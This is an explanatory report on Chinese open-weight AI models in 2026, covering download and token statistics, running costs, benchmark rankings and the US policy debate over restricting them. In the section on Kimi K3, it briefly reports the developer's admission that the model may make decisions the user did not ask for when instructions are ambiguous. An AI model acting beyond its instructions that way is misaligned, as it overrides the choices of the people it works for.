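# Chinese open-weight AI models and the Washington debate over restricting them (2026)

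## What are open-weight models, and why did Chinese ones become an issue in Washington?

By September 2026 Chinese companies had become the main suppliers of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Their models led downloads on Hugging Face, the largest platform for publishing such models, and the platform's chief executive said China was winning in open models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO*. Western developer tools also offered them alongside American models, including OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many competing models. Washington could not agree on a response. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) described a fight between people who saw the models as contraband and people who saw them as free competition. Meanwhile, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The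 Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### What a developer publishes, and what others can do with it

A language model calculates how likely each token (a piece of text, often part of a word) is to come next. Software converts the user's text into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce these probabilities. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are the numbers by which the layers multiply. A developer sets them by training the model to predict the next token in a vast quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. The trained weights encode grammar, facts, programming skill and the tendency to decline certain requests.

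The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model computes with, online. In practice, the release consists of a set of very large files, a description of the architecture (roughly, which numbers multiply which), some code to run the model, and a licence. R1, the model that drew worldwide attention to the Chinese startup DeepSeek in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, so at one byte each the files total about 671 gigabytes. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets their software send requests to the developer's servers.

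Anyone who has the files can run the model without asking the developer, though how easily depends on its size. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford survey of the Chinese developers (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes versions with around one billion weights that fit on a smartphone and flagships with 235 billion or even a trillion that need powerful computers. Many of the flagships use a design called mixture of experts, which splits the model into parts and sends each token through only a few of them. R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different parts. Running a flagship therefore still takes a company's servers.

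Anyone with a copy can also change it. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data to adapt it to a task, takes far less computing than training from scratch. Singapore's national AI programme chose to build its flagship language model this way from Alibaba's Qwen3. People also compress and merge models. The results are all called derivative models, and they can have mixed origins. DeepSeek made a set of small models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It took existing versions of Alibaba's Qwen and of Llama, from the American company Meta, and trained them on R1's answers. The Llama-based ones carry a Chinese company's name and learned their way of reasoning from R1, but they are built on an American model.

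The owner can also sell access, within the terms of the licence. Meinhardt and colleagues found that these terms loosened over time. In 2024 Alibaba limited some versions of Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3. Their 2025 releases, Qwen3 and R1, came with standard software licences (Apache 2.0 and MIT) that allow nearly any use, including resale. Moonshot AI, another Chinese startup, required large commercial users to credit its Kimi K2. Terms have recently begun to tighten again. With Kimi K3, in July 2026, Moonshot began requiring big hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, Sharma reports.

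A developer cannot take back a release. It can delete the files from its own page, but it has no full list of who holds copies and cannot turn those copies off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says that developers lose control once the weights are out, and opens with a contrasting case involving closed models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. Nobody could do that to R1, because every downloaded copy would keep working even if DeepSeek shut down its app and API. The developer does keep control of the next version, which it may publish on stricter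 terms or not at all.

### Three ways of using a Chinese model

Americans who say they use DeepSeek may mean any of three things, and much of the argument over risk and restriction depends on which one they mean.

If she opened DeepSeek's own app or wrote software that calls its API, her prompts go to DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the company then controls the data, which may be physically transferred to China, where the government could obtain it by legal or extralegal means, and competitors might too. The company can also log what she asks, put filters around the model, replace it overnight or cut off her access. This route is a large part of the business. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, notes that the leading Chinese developers sell API access to their systems as well as giving the weights away.

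She may instead be calling a copy run by an American host, a company that sells access to models from various developers. The weights can be identical, but her prompts go to the host, and DeepSeek never sees them and may not know this copy exists. She has to trust the host with her data, as she would any American cloud service. Because the host is subject to American law, it is also an obvious target for anyone who wants to restrict the models.

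A user's employer can instead download the weights and run the model on its own machines. Prompts can then stay within the company, and the employer decides whether and when to update the model. Regulators also have no intermediary selling access to the model that they could pressure.

Meinhardt and colleagues judge that running a model locally or on a trusted host greatly reduces the risk to data. Doing so does not by itself change how the model behaves. If a model's training has led it to avoid a political subject or comply with malicious instructions, every copy will do the same wherever it runs, unless someone fine-tunes the behavior out. The claim that "Chinese AI sends your data to Beijing" can therefore be a fair warning about the app but wrong about a copy on an isolated server, while concerns about censorship or security flaws may apply to both.

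The company hosting an open-weight model may itself be Chinese. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa, and there the concern about data returns even though the weights are open. Many people also use a Chinese model without having chosen it, because another company built their coding assistant or customer-service chatbot on one.

### Open weights are less than open source

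People in this debate often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) uses the two terms interchangeably, and Chinese leaders also speak of open source. For ordinary software, the term means that the public gets the source code, the human-readable instructions behind the program, and may study, change and rebuild it. An open-source model would likewise include the training code and either the training data or a thorough account of it. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe required by the standard definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. However, Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

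The difference matters most for trust. Someone who holds only the weights has a great deal of control over her copy of the model. She can test how it behaves and even study its inner workings, but she cannot look up what the developer trained it on or retrain it from scratch without a suspect batch of data.

### The developers

CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems, with Tencent and Baidu among them. Five others matter most here:

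- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, the broadest family, with models in many sizes and strong support for languages other than English and Chinese.
- DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which still funds it, and made its name with models that reason step by step.
- Moonshot AI, whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent, makes Kimi, a family aimed at programming and at agents, meaning models that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves.
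- Z.ai (Zhipu) began at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has state investors, and makes the general-purpose GLM models. It is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American goods and technology may not go without a licence.
- MiniMax, a startup of the same generation as Moonshot, publishes open-weight models under its own name.

### How the lead changed hands, 2022 to 2025

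In the early years, Chinese developers borrowed from American ones. In October 2022 the United States cut off exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese laboratories rushed to catch up, and many of them started from Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Alibaba announced its first Qwen model in April 2023, and DeepSeek was releasing capable models by the spring of 2024, but few Americans outside the field noticed.

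That changed after DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. Its ability and efficiency so shook investors that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in value of any company in American stock market history. President Trump called it "a wake-up call". Meinhardt and colleagues attribute R1's appeal to its being free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough for a lot of work, though it was not the best model for every purpose. They also find that DeepSeek succeeded with little, if any, direct government support, and that political recognition came only after its V3 model had drawn attention.

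Other Chinese companies soon followed with open-weight models of their own. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 came out in July. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes large companies taking the lead, startups close behind, and a growing belief among them that open release was no longer a short-term tactic but a long-term strategy. American companies responded too, and in August OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2 nearly six years earlier.

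In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, and by then most new derivative models there were built on Chinese ones. In early December, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Developers can game such rankings, so the exact order means little, but gaming is unlikely to explain so wide a gap when the download and derivative figures also favor Chinese models.

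### Why Washington took it up

Before R1, American policy circles mostly debated whether it was safe to publish powerful models. Afterwards they worried more about who would publish the models that everybody used. Chinese companies have kept releasing open-weight models, though many observers expected Beijing to end the problem by eventually forcing them to stop. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that the Chinese government has not settled how to balance openness against control.

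The issue became urgent in 2026 for two reasons. First, American companies were building the models into their products. In April two House committees began an investigation with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and in July they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. Second, the models were getting much better. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July came close to the best American models. Chan says K3 in particular showed that the gap was smaller than people in Washington and Silicon Valley had thought.

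The debate does not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of a ban. CNAS calls Chinese advanced AI a serious and growing threat to national security, but its main recommendations are for testing, warnings and work with allies. In a letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the Republican chairmen of the two House committees concede that companies have sound practical reasons for choosing these models. The chairmen want both closer scrutiny and better American alternatives. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues against a ban, saying it would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

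Nearly everyone compares the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese company whose cheap telecoms gear spread through rural American networks until Congress paid billions of dollars to remove it. In its joint report with the select committee on China that November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) argued that models are a harder problem because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products, and tracing the results is far more difficult than finding a radio on a tower. Sharma draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that models can be downloaded. Unlike a Huawei switch, a downloaded file can be copied and kept forever, and the vendor has no control over it. She argues that dependence comes from the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that gather around a family of models, and from waiting for its next release.

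## Do Chinese models lead global downloads, and what does a download count show?

Chinese open-weight models lead downloads on Hugging Face, and most of that lead comes from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. Many popular versions of the claim overstate the data by mixing figures for different periods and platforms or by treating downloads as users. Token counts from OpenRouter, the other common evidence, better reflect actual use but cover only the traffic that passes through that one company.

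### The download figures

The most quoted figure comes from Hugging Face's spring report of March 17, which gave Chinese models 41% of the past year's downloads, the largest share of any country (Hugging Face, 2026). According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, the period ran from February 2025 to February 2026 and American models had 36.5%. Chinese models therefore led by 4.5 percentage points but did not have a majority.

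The 41% is probably a share of the downloads that Hugging Face could assign to a country. The Chinese and American figures together leave only 22.5% for everyone else, but Hugging Face also attributes about half of all-time downloads to models with no clear home country, because individuals or scattered groups posted them.

China's lead is larger when the count includes only models that generate text. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of these language models from November 2023 to March 2026 and sorted them by the location of the developer's headquarters. They left out the search and image models that account for much of Hugging Face's traffic. Chinese models passed American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion total downloads, or about 56%, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

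A download figure from August has caused the most confusion. Fortune (2026) reported that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times in the previous six months, compared with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the 3 billion to Hugging Face's report *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out that the figure came from an email Alibaba sent to the press. Hugging Face itself counted 2.045 billion.

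The periods differ too. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* describes Alibaba's number as a cumulative total across all platforms, whereas Hugging Face's numbers cover its own platform for the first seven months of 2026. A cumulative total is more plausible than Fortune's six months. Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million total Qwen downloads by March, and adding Hugging Face's 2,045 million gives just under 3 billion. This is only a rough check, because the sum counts the first months of 2026 twice and those two counts cover different sets of models.

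If so, the popular comparison is between Alibaba's all-time downloads across all sites and seven months of its rivals' downloads on one site. Qwen still led on Hugging Face's own figures, with almost five times Google's downloads and nine times Meta's.

### What Hugging Face counts

Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the address that holds a model's files, whether a person clicked a button or a program fetched the files automatically. The count does not separate first downloads from repeats or show whether anyone ran the model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, assembled the platform's download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and treat downloads as the closest available proxy for adoption. That description is fair, but the proxy can be badly misleading in individual cases.

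A download count can be a poor measure of how much a model is used. Suppose a software company runs an automated test 1,000 times a day, each time on a blank machine that has to download a small Qwen model again. The tests add 365,000 downloads a year, though no customer uses the model. If another company downloads DeepSeek's R1 once, copies the files to its own servers and builds a chatbot with a million users, it adds only one download.

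Fewer than 10,000 of these test systems could produce all of Qwen's 2,045 million downloads in seven months, or about 9.6 million a day. Hugging Face acknowledges in its spring report that automated systems inflate the counts for small models, but does not estimate by how much. They also inflate Google's and Meta's counts, so they explain Qwen's lead only if they download Qwen disproportionately often. They may well do so, since Alibaba publishes many very small models, which take the least computing power to load in a test.

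Other gaps make the Chinese total too low. Hugging Face's counter doesn't include downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own distribution site. A cloud company may download a model once and then serve it to thousands of customers from its own copy. Volunteers also post converted versions of popular models under their own accounts, and those downloads count toward the volunteers' totals. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, says that Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers.

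These figures group models by where the developer is based and don't show where the downloaders are. Hugging Face finds that models are usually most popular in the region that produced them, so some of Qwen's downloads presumably come from developers in China. A large global total is therefore weak evidence of how many American companies use the models.

### Small models make up most of the total

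Most downloads are of models far smaller than the ones that alarmed Washington. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, among models whose size is known, those with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. The most downloaded model on the platform is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a years-old model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them. It had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, nearly four times as many as all of Google's models together. A high download count therefore doesn't show that a model is among the most capable.

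Qwen's lead depends heavily on such small models. Lambert and Brand found that six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. These small models are useful for tasks such as sorting documents or answering simple questions on a laptop, but their downloads are poor evidence that Chinese companies lead in the most capable models.

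In some larger sizes Chinese developers are behind. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each size class as of May 23, 2026, and adding up their figures gives a mixed picture:

| Size, in billions of weights | Chinese developers | American developers | European developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 39.0 million | 47.9 million | none in the top ten |
| 100 to 250 | 19.5 million | 37.8 million | 20.8 million |
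| Over 250 | 94.7 million | 24.5 million | none in the top ten |

These are lifetime totals, which favor older models such as Meta's Llama. Still, the whole American figure in the middle row comes from one fairly recent model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Lambert and Brand also compare each model with others of similar size at the same age, and by that measure gpt-oss-120b is one of the strongest releases from any country. At 180 days after release, it had about 20 times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class, while DeepSeek's V3.2 never matched the tenth-ranked model in its own class.

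The Chinese startups account for only a small share of downloads. According to theCUBE Research, Moonshot had roughly 37 million downloads in the first seven months of 2026, and Qwen had about 55 times as many. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much to start the debate in Washington, but the download lead would look the same without it. Few people can run a model that large themselves, so most of its users reach it through a host or Moonshot's own service, without downloading it.

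### Derivative models

Counting derivatives avoids the problem of repeat downloads, because each derivative requires someone to work with the original model. When people post a fine-tuned or compressed model on Hugging Face, they can name the model they started from, so anyone can count each model family's derivatives.

Qwen also leads in derivatives. According to Constellation Research, the August report lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen's figure is 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta, so Qwen has more than Google and Meta combined. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, including the weeks between major launches. Among new derivatives of the language models that Lambert and Brand follow, Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

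Other totals differ because people count differently. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, put Qwen's derivatives at more than 100,000 in March. Hugging Face reported more than 113,000 the same month, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August. Lambert and Brand use stricter rules than any of these, excluding conversions for local use and derivatives with five downloads or fewer, and they still had to discount a burst of spam in June 2024.

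Qwen's lead in derivatives comes from adapters, small files of extra weights that adjust a model while leaving the original unchanged. Adapters are a normal way to fine-tune a model, and the cheapest. They make up about 70% of an earlier total of 134,553 Qwen derivatives, according to *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face. In the separate category of fine-tuned models, Qwen has 28,908 derivatives, fewer than Google's 32,433 or the 33,112 across Meta's two accounts, although many of Meta's probably start from older models for speech or translation.

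All these counts cover only what people choose to publish. A bank that fine-tunes Qwen on its own records will keep the result private, as will a startup whose product depends on an adapted model. Counts of public derivatives therefore can't show whether companies privately adapt American models more often than Chinese ones.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes a measure of use, the number of tokens each model processes. It credits those tokens to the model's developer, wherever the model runs, so a request to a copy of DeepSeek on an American server still counts as use of a Chinese model.

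Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion tokens in the week of August 3 to 9, 2026, according to Zhang, who took the figure from the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The figure in circulation for American models that week was 9.17 trillion. Chinese models made up 79% of the two combined. But Zhang also gives a total of 69 trillion tokens for the whole platform, so the two national figures leave out more than a third of the traffic.

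The missing tokens belong to models outside the top of the ranking. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives the equivalent figures for a week in November and states that they count only the nine busiest models. The September figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* must have a similar limit, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna alone accounts for 18.2 trillion of the 21.8 trillion American tokens that week, and the remaining 3.6 trillion could hardly cover every other American model on the platform. The October figures from Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, are also consistent with a total for a handful of leading models. The August totals almost certainly count only leading models too.

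| Week in 2026 | Chinese tokens (trillions) | American tokens (trillions) | All OpenRouter tokens (trillions) | Chinese share of the two national totals | Chinese share of all tokens, at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 3–9 | 34.25 | 9.17 | 69 | 79% | 50% | Zhang for the Chinese and overall totals |
| September 7–13 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 | 74% | 48% | Yicai Global |
| October 5–11 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 172 | 82% | 50% | Chu |
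| November 16–22 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 210 | 85% | 53% | Yicai Global |

The 50% for August is a minimum, because some of the less popular models are Chinese too. If all of them were, the share would be 87%. A figure of 79% would be right only if the less popular models split between the countries in the same proportion as the leaders. That is doubtful, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer many models, and their traffic may be spread across more models. The data support only the claim that the Chinese share was at least about half.

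The lead is also recent. By Yicai Global's count, Chinese models had been ahead for 30 weeks in a row by November 22, since around the start of May. A year earlier, only one of the nine busiest models was Chinese. Lambert and Brand report that Chinese models had 72.7% of OpenRouter tokens as early as January 2026, but they count only open models, and only the top ten each month. Chinese companies first came to dominate the use of open models on the platform, and some months later led among the busiest models of any kind.

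A few models now account for most of that lead. In early December, seven of the ten most used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* were Chinese. They processed about 125 trillion tokens in a week, compared with 22 trillion for the three American models. A single version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion of the Chinese total. Its traffic had fallen 28% from the week before, and traffic to Tencent's Hy4 flash had fallen 65%. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models by changing a line of code, so one week's ranking is weak evidence of lasting dependence.

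Tokens also vary widely in how much work they represent. If a coding agent works on a 50,000-token program and sends the whole program again at each of the forty steps it takes to fix a bug, that single repair adds two million tokens to the count. The host stores its results for the unchanged part and reads them back at each step, which is called a cache read and costs very little. Yicai Global reports that cache reads made up about 90% of V4.1 Flash's September traffic. Token counts are therefore also a poor guide to spending. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) found that spending on the platform rose only 7.6-fold between January and November.

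### How much of the market OpenRouter misses

OpenRouter's totals cover only requests sent through it. According to Yicai Global, they exclude use through developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' private servers and consumer apps. That leaves out conversations in the ChatGPT app and requests that companies send directly to Anthropic or Google. It also leaves out use of DeepSeek's own app and API, so the totals undercount both American and Chinese models.

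OpenRouter's data probably favors the Chinese models on balance, though, because the service is likely to attract the customers most interested in cheap models. An intermediary is useful to developers who want to compare prices and switch often, but a company that has settled on Claude or GPT has little reason to use one.

Figures from Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications and also passes on AI requests, support this suspicion. Open models from all countries handled nearly a third of the AI requests on its platform in June 2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. On OpenRouter, open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens of the models it names individually, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* by the investor Tunguz (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Vercel's counts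 requests and OpenRouter's counts tokens. But a gap that wide suggests that OpenRouter's customers are unusual and that its rankings do not represent shares of the world market.

### Which claims hold

Chinese companies have led downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face since the summer of 2025. Qwen's fivefold lead over Google is too large for any plausible correction to remove. Lambert and Brand also find that the other measures of use follow the same trend as downloads, which would be surprising if automated systems had produced the whole lead. Developers who publish their work start from Qwen more often than from any other model family, though most of what they publish is lightweight.

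The claim that Chinese models lead is harder to defend if it implies that many companies are equally far ahead. China's share of downloads comes mainly from Alibaba, and its share of recent tokens on OpenRouter comes mainly from DeepSeek. The startups whose large models have impressed engineers have a modest share of both.

These figures do not justify Fortune's description of Qwen as the world's "No. 1 artificial-intelligence model." Download counts exclude closed models, and OpenRouter handles only a fraction of closed-model traffic. Measuring all AI use would require figures from the companies that run the apps and APIs. The Hugging Face and OpenRouter totals also don't show who runs Chinese models in the United States or for what, which a claim about American dependence would need to establish.

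## How capable are the leading Chinese models, and what do they cost to run?

In the autumn of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models matched American closed models released about two or three months earlier on general tests, though the gap was wider on harder tests. They cost much less per token than the most expensive closed models, but no less than some of the mid-priced ones. They are so large that most organisations have to use them through a hosting provider.

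### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. According to the launch page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and is designed for long programming jobs, office work and reasoning. K3 accepts images as well as text. Its context window, the most text it can consider at once, is a million tokens, or roughly 1,500 pages.

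Moonshot also says K3's output can become unstable if the user's software doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, or if someone switches to K3 partway through a session. K3 may also make decisions the user did not ask for when instructions are ambiguous. Moonshot concedes "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, is about a quarter of the size. Z.ai's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists 744 billion parameters, while SemiAnalysis counts 753 billion in the published files. The model also has a million-token context window and is designed for long programming tasks, but it handles only text.

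The licences differ more than the designs. GLM-5.2 has the standard MIT licence, as R1 does, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. K3 has a modified MIT licence (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Moonshot had already modified the licence for K2, but that change only required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The separate agreement for big hosting businesses came with K3.

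### Why only part of the model works on each token

Both models use the mixture-of-experts design, as R1 does. Most of their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. GLM-5.2 uses 8 of 256, plus a shared expert that processes every token, according to the cloud company Vultr.

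EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, uses 104 billion parameters for each token. K3 should use the same number, because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. That is 3.7% of the model's parameters, a larger share than the 1.8% of experts used for each token, because some parts outside the experts process every token.

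Each active parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition per token, so K3 needs roughly 208 billion operations per token, while a model of the same size that used every parameter would need 5.6 trillion. GLM-5.2, with 40 billion active parameters, needs about 80 billion. As a result, the host's chips can process many more tokens per hour, and the host can charge less for each.

### The memory needed to hold the weights

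All the experts still have to stay in memory, however few of them each token uses.

Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The published files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes by Willison's account, probably because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the files takes twelve chips, which requires two standard eight-chip servers.

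Even that leaves little memory for users' conversations, and Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more. A host with thousands of customers can keep that many chips busy because different customers' tokens go to different experts at the same time, but a company with twenty programmers would be paying for chips that mostly sat idle.

GLM-5.2 is easier to run. Z.ai publishes a version that stores each weight in one byte, so it takes up about 753 gigabytes and fits on six H200 GPUs. A large company could run it on a single server, though few individuals could.

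Most users therefore rent access, and hosts can compete on price. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* lists GLM-5.2's successor at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the same as Z.ai charges, and at half those prices for jobs that can wait 24 hours. Quality can also vary between hosts. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, launched an index of how much of an open model's accuracy each host preserves.

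### How they ranked at release

Artificial Analysis combines the results of several benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, into its Intelligence Index. K3 scored 57 in July and took third place, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, the leading open model until then, scored 51.

K3 did even better on Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. It tied with Sol on general text. GLM-5.2 had reached second place on Arena's web development ranking. Voters choose the result they prefer, so an attractive page can win even if the code behind it is poor.

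Moonshot's own results for K3 are mixed. On SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42, ahead of Sol's 39 and Fable 5's 35. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5, behind Fable 5's 53.3. K3 also came first on Program Bench, 0.2 points ahead of Sol. But Moonshot ran K3 in its own coding software and took Sol's score from the independent evaluator Vals AI, so a gap that small doesn't show which model is better.

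Private tests are better evidence than public ones because developers cannot train their models on the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results on one such test, AA-Briefcase, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar work from thousands of files. K3 came second only to Fable 5, so its high scores on public tests do not come just from practice on them. However, it took 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

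K3 was also unreliable on facts. In Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, it answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, K2.6. But on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time rather than declining to answer, up from 39%.

### The successors, and the position in November and December

Z.ai and Moonshot both improved their models without building larger ones. GLM-5.3, released in August, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the gains to post-training, TechNode (2026) reports. In post-training, a developer takes a model that already predicts text well and trains it to carry out tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 7 points higher than GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, tying with K3, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

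Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the same approach. K3.1 Pro, announced on October 23, is K3 with far more post-training. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Artificial Analysis measured K3.1 Pro at 67.2% on the same test, slightly above Moonshot's figure, according to EconoTimes.

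K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which each scored 53. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the first time a model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so highly against the frontier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it also overtook DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. V4.1 Flash is the most used model on OpenRouter, so developers there evidently don't choose models by test scores alone.

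Within weeks American companies had pulled ahead again. By November 17, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points and Opus 5.5 with 59, about 3 points below Astra. K3.1 Pro had been 3 points below Opus 5.5 in October, which suggests that it trailed Astra by roughly 6 points and Fable 5.2 by more.

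EconoTimes reported a larger gap on December 4, putting K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. But that would put the leaders at only 57 to 59, lower than Artificial Analysis had them in November, so the article may be mixing scores from different versions of the index. The exact gap is uncertain, but by either account it had grown since October.

### How many months behind?

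The most direct estimate of the lag is that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed American model. EconoTimes takes this figure from the Progress Index, which launched in late October and measures how long a model takes to reach a level set by an earlier one. On the same index, Amazon's open-weight Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Fable 5.

K3's lag is similar on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows GPT-5.5 already leading the index on April 30, and K3 matched its score at least eleven weeks later. K3.1 Pro's lag looks even shorter, because it passed GPT-6 Astra about seven weeks after Artificial Analysis tested that model.

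Such estimates depend heavily on the test, as the changing scores on the Intelligence Index show. *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026) gives the October score for K3, and *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the September scores for the closed models.

| Model | July | August to early September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 60 | 44 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 53 | – | – |
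| GLM-5.3 | – | 60 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 55 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 61 | 53 | about 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 66 | 53 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 58 | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | about 62 |

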